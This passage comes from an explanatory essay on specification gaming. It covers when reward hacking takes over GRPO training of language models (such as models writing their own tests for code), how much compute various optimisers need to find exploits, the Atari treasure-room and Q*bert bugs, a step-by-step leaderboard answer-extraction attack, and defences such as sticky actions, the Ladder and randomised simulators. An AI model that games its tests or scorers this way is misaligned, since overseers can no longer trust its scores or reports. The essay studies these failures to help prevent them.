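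The onset depended on much more than how often the model hacked before training. Some models that initially hacked more often took longer to reach it. The onset also tended to come earlier when the easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that when the hard problems are grouped at the end, the model finds few correct answers to compete with the exploits.

Lowering the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 may have prevented a takeover in most runs. At the lower rate, the median takeover onset was the same in every random split of the ten runs. We would expect this if most runs finished training without a takeover, because Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for such runs.

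Generating more answers per problem could also make the onset come at an earlier step, since a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. But going from 16 to 64 answers per problem raises the number of answers per step from 256 to 1,024, so the takeover uses more answers in total unless the onset comes in a quarter as many steps or fewer.

### Predicting the onset

SimHack itself is a small statistical model that predicts the onset without doing the full training run. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that the language model's answer will be correct, an exploit or something else. It draws imaginary answers from these probabilities, updates the probabilities as training would, and repeats. In simplified form, the update is

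new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour and β adds new tendencies, including ones that spread from one problem to another. Both depend on the answers just drawn, and SimHack learns how from records of real training runs.

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs with the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight training recipes with the larger model, with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs to predict the median of five others with the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%. Onset therefore varies considerably between runs of the same recipe, and a compute estimate based on one or two runs could be far from typical.

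The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. SimHack also requires measuring how the larger model behaves before training. To do this, Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, about a million in total and roughly 20 times as many as in an average training run at the default settings. The 133 GPU-hours don't include this sampling, which is needed only once per model and requires no backpropagation.

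They also used SimHack to choose four orderings of the problems that should delay hacking. In real training, the exploit took 96.6% more steps on average to take over than with four other orderings. These included a random order, but also one that put the problems most prone to hacking first and one that put the easy problems first. The delay relative to a random order alone would be a better measure of what a developer could expect.

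### The prices side by side

The table also includes the eight GRPO runs with little or no KL penalty from Qiu and colleagues' experiment on short answers. Each run generated 60,000 answers.

| Exploit | Optimiser | Computation | Runs with the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million-point bug in Q*bert | Canonical evolution strategy | 4,000 processor-hours per run | 1 of 3 |
| Floating solar panels | Program search | At most 104 proposals before the exploit | The one search described |
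| Nearly empty transaction schedule | Program search | 200 proposals and about 6.8 million tokens per run | 3 of 120 |
| Meaningless short answers | GRPO, 7 billion parameters | 60,000 answers per run | 2 to 4 of 8 |
| Self-written tests for code | GRPO, 4 billion parameters | About 49 GPU-hours per run | Depends on the recipe |

These rows shouldn't be ranked, because their order can depend on whether computation is measured in hours or operations. The Q*bert run used about 80 times as many hours as the coding run, but on much weaker processors. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. If each processor in the Q*bert study performed 50 billion per second, the coding run could have performed about 75 times as many operations as the Q*bert run.

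The rows also cover different stages. The solar figure covers the search only up to an exploit, while the coding and Q*bert figures cover whole runs. The coding figure therefore includes any training after hacking had taken over, and the Q*bert bug may have appeared hours before the end of the run. None of the figures includes the compute used to train the original language models, although those models' knowledge may be why an exploit took 100 proposals instead of millions.

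Most importantly, some flaws are easier to exploit than others. Almost any method can exploit a scorer that ignores gravity, but a bug that requires a particular sequence of hops is harder to exploit. A low compute figure may therefore reflect an easy flaw more than an efficient optimiser.

### The missing measurement

A fair comparison of methods would measure how much computation each one needs to find its first exploit in the same flawed simulator. None of the studies behind these figures does this. Qiu and colleagues came closest, using the same flawed reward for GRPO and an evolution strategy. GRPO needed between 120,000 and 240,000 answers per hacked run at the two lowest penalties, while the evolution strategy generated 720,000 answers across its 12 runs without a hack. But these counts cover whole runs, including any answers generated after the first exploit. The researchers saved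 each model every 200 iterations, so testing the saved copies could show, to within 12,000 answers, when hacking began.

A better experiment would use a simulator with a known flaw and a reliable test for whether a solution exploits it. It would record when each search method first produced an exploit and when the method adopted one as its current solution. A genetic algorithm with elitism might do both in the same generation, whereas an evolution strategy might produce the exploit many times and never adopt it. Recording evaluations, operations and elapsed time would show whether the ranking of methods depended on the unit of measurement.

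The experiment would need many runs per method because the onset of the exploit varies so much. It would also have to count runs that never found the exploit as needing more than their full compute budget. This seems feasible. Ten runs for each of four methods, at 49 GPU-hours per run, would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the 9,000 that Deng and colleagues used to collect their data.

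## What does a fixed environment make possible?

An exploit that takes thousands of processor-hours to find may take only seconds to reuse. It keeps working as long as the parts of the environment it depends on stay the same. The parts that can stay the same are the rules, the starting state, the random seed and the scorer.

### Rules, starting state, seed and scorer

If the rules that determine the result of each action contain a flaw, the flaw is present in every attempt, so a search can find it in one attempt and use thousands more to exploit it better. The exploit may also work from many starting positions. Sims's simulator, for example, miscalculated fast twitches no matter where the creature was in the water.

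If every attempt begins from the same starting state and the rules involve no randomness, the same list of actions always has the same result. A search can build a high-scoring list by trial and error, and a player can then replay it without looking at the screen.

A random seed is a number that a program uses to generate its chance events, and the same seed always produces the same events. Suppose a player has to guess ten rolls of a die, and the score is the number of correct guesses. With new rolls in every game, the chance of guessing all ten is about one in 60 million. With a fixed seed, a search can change one guess at a time and check how the score changes. It can find all ten rolls in at most 41 games and win every game after that.

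If the scorer compares answers with a fixed hidden key, each score reveals a little about the key, and a search with enough tries can reconstruct much of it.

An environment's rules, scorer and seed can vary separately. A card game that reshuffles for every hand has fixed rules and a fixed scorer, but its seed changes, so a list of moves that won one hand may lose the next.

### Paying for discovery once

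If an exploit costs D to find and r to use, and someone uses it m times, the average cost per use is

D/m + r

If a search takes 1,000 hours to find an exploit in a fixed environment and each use takes a minute, 10,000 uses take an average of about seven minutes each, including the search. If the environment changes after every use and the exploit stops working, each use requires another 1,000-hour search.

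A program can also save the complete state of a simulator and restore it later, so discovering an exploit takes much less compute. Suppose an exploit has five stages, and random actions complete each stage about once in 100 tries. A search that always starts from the beginning needs about 10 billion tries. If it can recognise progress and save the state after each completed stage, it needs only about 100 tries per stage, or 500 in total.

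### Playing Atari from memory

The original Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did early versions of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to test learning algorithms on Atari games. Each game always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that exploits this predictability.

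The Brute keeps a tree of the action sequences it has tried and what happened after each one. Because the same actions always produce the same result, it only has to try a sequence once to know its score. It follows the best sequence so far and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

This counts as specification gaming because the researchers wanted to test whether an algorithm could make good decisions in many situations, and replaying a memorised list of actions requires no decisions. To discourage memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions". At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

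The table compares the Brute with DQN, which trains a neural network to predict the future reward from each action. Both played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
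| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions cut the Brute's scores by 62% to 100%, while DQN's changed by 11% at most. The scores of a third method, which learns from hand-designed features of the image, fell by 1% to 19%. Machado and colleagues consider only the Brute substantially affected, but the third method's lower scores suggest that the randomness made some games harder or that this method had also relied slightly on determinism.

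The Brute did so badly because it replays a memorised list of actions, and with sticky actions each change of action has only a 75% chance of happening on time. The average delay is only a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds, which hardly affects a player that reacts to the screen. But if a memorised list has 100 changes, the chance that they all happen on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion. Many late changes do no harm, but one that puts the player in a different place can make the rest of the list useless.

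### Why a random start isn't enough

Before sticky actions were introduced, researchers often made the player do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start of each game. This changes the starting state but leaves everything after it deterministic. There are only 31 possible starts, so a search could memorise a separate list of actions for each one, using at most about 31 times the compute of the original search. In Freeway, waiting has no effect. Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still perform well with random starts.

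In Q\*bert, a player can trigger a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Random starts didn't fully prevent this in Chrabaszcz and colleagues' study, where the network still triggered the million-point bug in 8 of 30 test games.

Replacing some of the player's actions with random ones would also disrupt memorised lists, but it would hurt players that react to the screen too. In Q\*bert, one wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. With sticky actions, a careful player can release the joystick before landing near the edge, so the game will probably not repeat the hop.

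### Go-Explore: find a solution first, then make it reliable

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player may need hundreds of precise actions to earn the next reward. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues treated the fixed game as an advantage in *Go-Explore* (2019). Their algorithm first searches for a high-scoring list of actions in a version of the game without randomness, then trains a neural network to achieve similar scores when randomness is added.

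The search keeps an archive of situations it has reached. It shrinks each frame to a greyscale grid of 11 by 8 squares and treats frames with the same grid as one situation. It picks a situation from the archive, restores the saved state of the game and takes up to 100 random actions. It then adds any new situations to the archive, and replaces the stored route to an old one if the new route scores higher, or scores the same in fewer steps. This phase uses no neural network. Restoring saved states instead of replaying the actions that led to them cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold.

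Ecoffet and colleagues ran this search 100 times for 1.2 billion frames each, and 57 of the runs completed the first level. Those 57 took an average of 640 million frames, or about 11 hours on a machine with 22 processor cores. A game lasts at most 400,000 frames under the usual time limit, so replaying a solution takes less than a thousandth as much simulation as finding it.

Most of these runs also found an exploit. The first level ends in a treasure room, which the player normally leaves after a short time. A specific sequence of actions keeps the player there indefinitely, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 runs (89%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 96%), the highest-scoring list of actions used this bug. These runs are much better evidence of how often a search finds a bug than the three runs on Q\*bert.

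A second version of the search recorded the player's position, room, level and keys instead of shrinking the image. It explored more often from the highest level reached so far, so it spent less time on the bug. The search could still have exploited the treasure room, but it scored more by completing further levels.

### What reliability took

The second phase trains a network on the lists from the first phase, with sticky actions and random starts. Training begins near the end of a list. Once the network does as well as the list from that point, the starting point moves back a little, and this continues until the network can play from the beginning.

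The best lists averaged 57,439 points in the game without randomness, and the trained networks averaged 43,763 with it. Before training the networks, the researchers removed lists that used the treasure-room bug, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of randomness, and the experiment doesn't show whether randomness would have stopped the exploit.

Training took 4.35 billion frames on average. Each network learned from ten lists, each from a different successful run. At a success rate of 57%, ten successes take about 17.5 runs, or 21 billion frames, so discovery took about five times as many frames as training if we count every run. Training took nearly seven times as many frames as a single successful search needed to complete the first level, and Ecoffet and colleagues were surprised that reliability took more frames than discovery. Using only one list would have avoided most of the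 searching, but training from one list succeeded just 40% of the time.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) tested a later version on 11 games. In the second phase, scores rose on seven games, fell on three and stayed the same on one. The table shows the three games where scores fell and three of the seven where they rose.

| Game | Search, no randomness | Trained network, sticky actions |
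|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Venture | 3,074 | 2,281 |
| Solaris | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Pitfall | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Centipede | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |

The second phase usually added 10 billion frames of training, and the network could combine the best parts of ten lists, so the rises don't mean that randomness has no downside.

### The busy highway

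Some solutions to a fixed game can't be made reliable. The 2019 paper gives the example of a player that must cross a busy highway, either by running between the cars or by taking a longer route over a bridge. If the traffic is the same in every game, a search will eventually find a safe moment to run, and it will keep that route because it is shorter. When the traffic varies, no player can run across safely, and the second phase has only useless lists of actions to learn from.

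If running succeeds in 1% of traffic patterns, a search has a 95% chance of finding a safe run within about 300 tries. That run then works every time in the fixed game, but in only 1% of games with other traffic patterns.

One remedy is to keep more of the solutions from the first phase, so that some of them use the bridge. Another is to include randomness from the beginning. The search then can't use a saved state or a memorised list of actions to return to a promising situation, so it has to train a network that can get there. The 2020 paper tested this approach on two games, with extra information about the player's position. It scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, against 1,731,645 for the version with saved states and the same kind of information. On Pitfall it scored 20,093, against 102,571. The scores without saved states were still rising when training stopped, so the gap might have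 narrowed. The paper also reports that solutions that couldn't be made reliable weren't a major problem in its experiments.

### How evaluation changed

Go-Explore started a debate about whether researchers should allow deterministic training if the final test includes randomness. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) proposed using sticky actions in both training and testing, arguing that real tasks don't become predictable during training. Ecoffet and colleagues allowed deterministic training, but by 2020 they described random starts alone as a deprecated test and left out earlier results that relied on them.

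Researchers used to test leading AI systems mainly on Atari games, but now compare them mostly on benchmarks of practical tasks, such as fixing software or using websites. These benchmarks can be just as easy to game. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found ways to get nearly perfect scores on most of the popular agent benchmarks they examined without solving any tasks.

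### Extracting answers from a fixed test set

In a machine learning competition, participants usually submit answers to a set of questions, and the organiser scores them against a hidden key. A public leaderboard shows the scores, and participants can submit again to the same test set, which is a fixed black box to them.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone could climb the leaderboard without studying the questions. Suppose every answer is 0 or 1, and the leaderboard uses n of them. The attack has four steps:

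- Submit k sets of random answers.
- Record the score of each set.
- Keep the sets that got at least half of the answers right.
- For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets gave.

Suppose there are n = 4,000 questions and k = 1,000 random sets of answers. A random set gets 2,000 answers right on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. Around 500 sets score at least 2,000 and are kept, and these average about 2,025, or 50.6%. A majority vote among the kept sets increases this small advantage. For any one question, about 253 of the 500 are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the majority is right about 61% of the time.

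In general, the expected score is about

Φ(√(k/πn))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. When k is much smaller than n, the gain over 50% grows in proportion to √(k/n), as Blum and Hardt proved. Four times as many submissions roughly double the gain, and four times as many questions halve it.

| Random submissions | Expected score, 4,000 questions | Expected score, 100,000 questions |
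|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.6% | 50.7% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 52.2% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 54.5% |

The final submission would still score about 50% on new questions. Blum and Hardt showed this in an experiment with 12,000 questions, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. Without needing to know which questions counted, the attacker raised the score on those 4,000 but not on the other 8,000.

The attack resembles one update of the OpenAI-style evolution strategy, which also combines random variations according to their scores. The attack doesn't need precise scores. It would still work if they were rounded to the nearest percentage point, even though rounding would hide the effect of changing a single answer out of 4,000.

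### Telling participants less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best, so an attacker learns almost nothing from most random submissions. Even without a margin, only about seven of 1,000 random submissions would beat the previous best, leaving the attacker about seven useful sets to combine instead of 500.

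With the Ladder, the worst possible error in the leaderboard is roughly proportional to

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also recalculated a real competition's leaderboard, using 1,785 submissions, and the rankings barely changed. Ordinary participants would lose little except feedback on very small improvements.

The guarantee is weak for small test sets. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about a million questions, although it notes that no known attack does as much damage as the guarantee allows. It adds that someone could defeat the Ladder by opening a new account for every submission, since each account starts without a previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes another attack, which uses the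 best scores the Ladder reveals and can severely inflate results when the test set is small.

Competitions often keep a second set of questions for the final ranking. This works well because participants can't use scores from that set to improve their answers. If the organiser reused these questions in the next competition and published the scores, the scores would begin to reveal information about the answers to these questions too.

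### What variation removes

Suppose an exploit has a probability q of surviving one change to the environment. If it has to survive k independent changes, its chance of surviving them all is

qᵏ

An exploit with a 90% chance of surviving each change to the environment has a 35% chance of surviving ten independent changes. If its chance of surviving each change is 50%, its chance of surviving all ten is about 0.1%. Varying the environment is therefore very effective against exploits that depend on exact timing or a particular starting position.

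Varying the simulator does not remove a flaw that every version shares. If an exploit works in each version with probability q = 1, the probability that it works in all k versions is 1ᵏ, which is 1 for any k. Feldt could have tested each braking program on aircraft of a thousand different weights and speeds, but every landing would have used the same faulty force calculation. The overflow would have disappeared only if some versions had calculated the force differently.

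Suppose a simulator has 100 exploits, 10 from flaws that all versions share and 90 that each have a 50% chance of surviving each change. After ten changes, we would expect the 10 shared exploits and an average of 0.09 of the other 90 to remain, so ten more changes would remove almost nothing. A researcher who saw exploits disappear during the first few changes might wrongly conclude that more variation would remove the rest.

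The formula also applies only if the search found its exploit before the changes began. If the environment varies during the search, selection favours exploits that survive variation. An exploit can even adapt to each version, as when Ofria's digital organisms stopped replicating in the test environment. If the number of versions is limited, such as the same 100 used over and over, the search can find a separate exploit for each.

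Varying the environment does less to prevent exploits if the score is an average across versions. An exploit that scores 10 in 30% of versions and 0 in the rest averages 3, which beats an intended solution that always scores 1. Adding more versions makes that average more precise but doesn't lower it. Scoring each candidate by its worst result would rule out the exploit, but it would also penalise intended solutions that occasionally fail. A solution that succeeds in 98% of versions has only a 36% chance of succeeding in all 50 versions in a test.

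### Making the unreliable parts of a simulator random

Robotics researchers in the 1990s were already using variation to deal with inaccurate simulators. Evolving a controller on a real robot was slow, and in one experiment it took 65 hours to evolve a way for a small wheeled robot called a Khepera to move around without collisions. The usual alternative was to make the simulator as accurate as possible. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey did this in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, using detailed equations and measurements from a real Khepera.

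In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) proposed accurately modelling only the few interactions that the robot needs for its task. The programmer also has to include other features in the simulator, which may not match reality. Jakobi's method varies these features at random from trial to trial. A controller that depends on them will succeed in some trials and fail in others, so a controller that uses only the accurately modelled parts should score higher on average.

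For example, a programmer may know that a sensor returns a number between 0 and 13 in a certain situation, but not which number. If the simulator always returns 7, evolution may produce a controller that works only at 7. If the way the simulator picks the number changes from trial to trial, a successful controller can rely only on the number being between 0 and 13.

No simulator models even the important interactions perfectly, so a controller also has to tolerate small errors in how they are modeled. Jakobi notes that controllers that constantly correct their own movements tend to do this well.

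Jakobi tested the method on two robots. A Khepera performed a simple memory task, and a larger robot hung from an overhead frame learned to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle. The simulators were very simple and used look-up tables instead of detailed physics. In both cases, controllers that succeeded reliably in simulation also worked on the real robot, even under very noisy conditions.

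This method can work with any simulator, however inaccurate or incomplete, as Jakobi suggested, but only if the programmer varies every part that doesn't match reality. Jakobi says that identifying those parts is the hardest step. Many are accidents of how someone wrote the code. For example, Feldt's force calculation overflowed at a certain number, and nobody would have thought to randomise that number because the overflow was unknown.

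### What variation costs

Varying the environment requires more evaluations. In a fixed, deterministic simulator, one run of each candidate is enough to compare them. If scores vary between versions of the environment with a standard deviation of 10, and one candidate is 2 points better on average, then after 50 runs of each, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 2. The better candidate would score lower about 16% of the time. With 200 runs of each, it would score lower about 2% of the time. Testing both candidates on the same versions usually reduces the number of runs needed, and choosing new versions for each generation prevents the search from overfitting to one set.

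Variation can also lower the scores of methods that don't game the simulator, though it is often hard to tell by how much. Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow, an improved form of DQN, under stricter rules that included sticky actions. Its median score fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the human world record. But the new rules also stopped the algorithm from using the loss of a life as a training signal and made it choose from all 18 joystick actions, so sticky actions may explain only part of the fall.

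The harm from randomness can depend on the algorithm as much as on the task. Curiosity-driven algorithms, for example, reward a player for reaching situations that the algorithm predicted badly, and random events are always hard to predict. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested one such algorithm, BYOL-Explore, on Montezuma's Revenge. With sticky actions and curiosity as its only reward, it stopped finding new rooms almost immediately. A modified version that separates unpredictable events from unfamiliar ones explored most of the rooms, and it did as well as the original without sticky actions.

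The amount of variation matters too, as it did with temperature in the learned model of Doom. *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Carvalho and Nolfi, 2022) argues that evolution needs varied conditions to produce controllers that work on real robots, but that researchers lack good methods for choosing how much to vary the robot's starting state and sensor noise. A range that is too narrow leaves exploits in place, but widening it too far can make the task harder than the real one.
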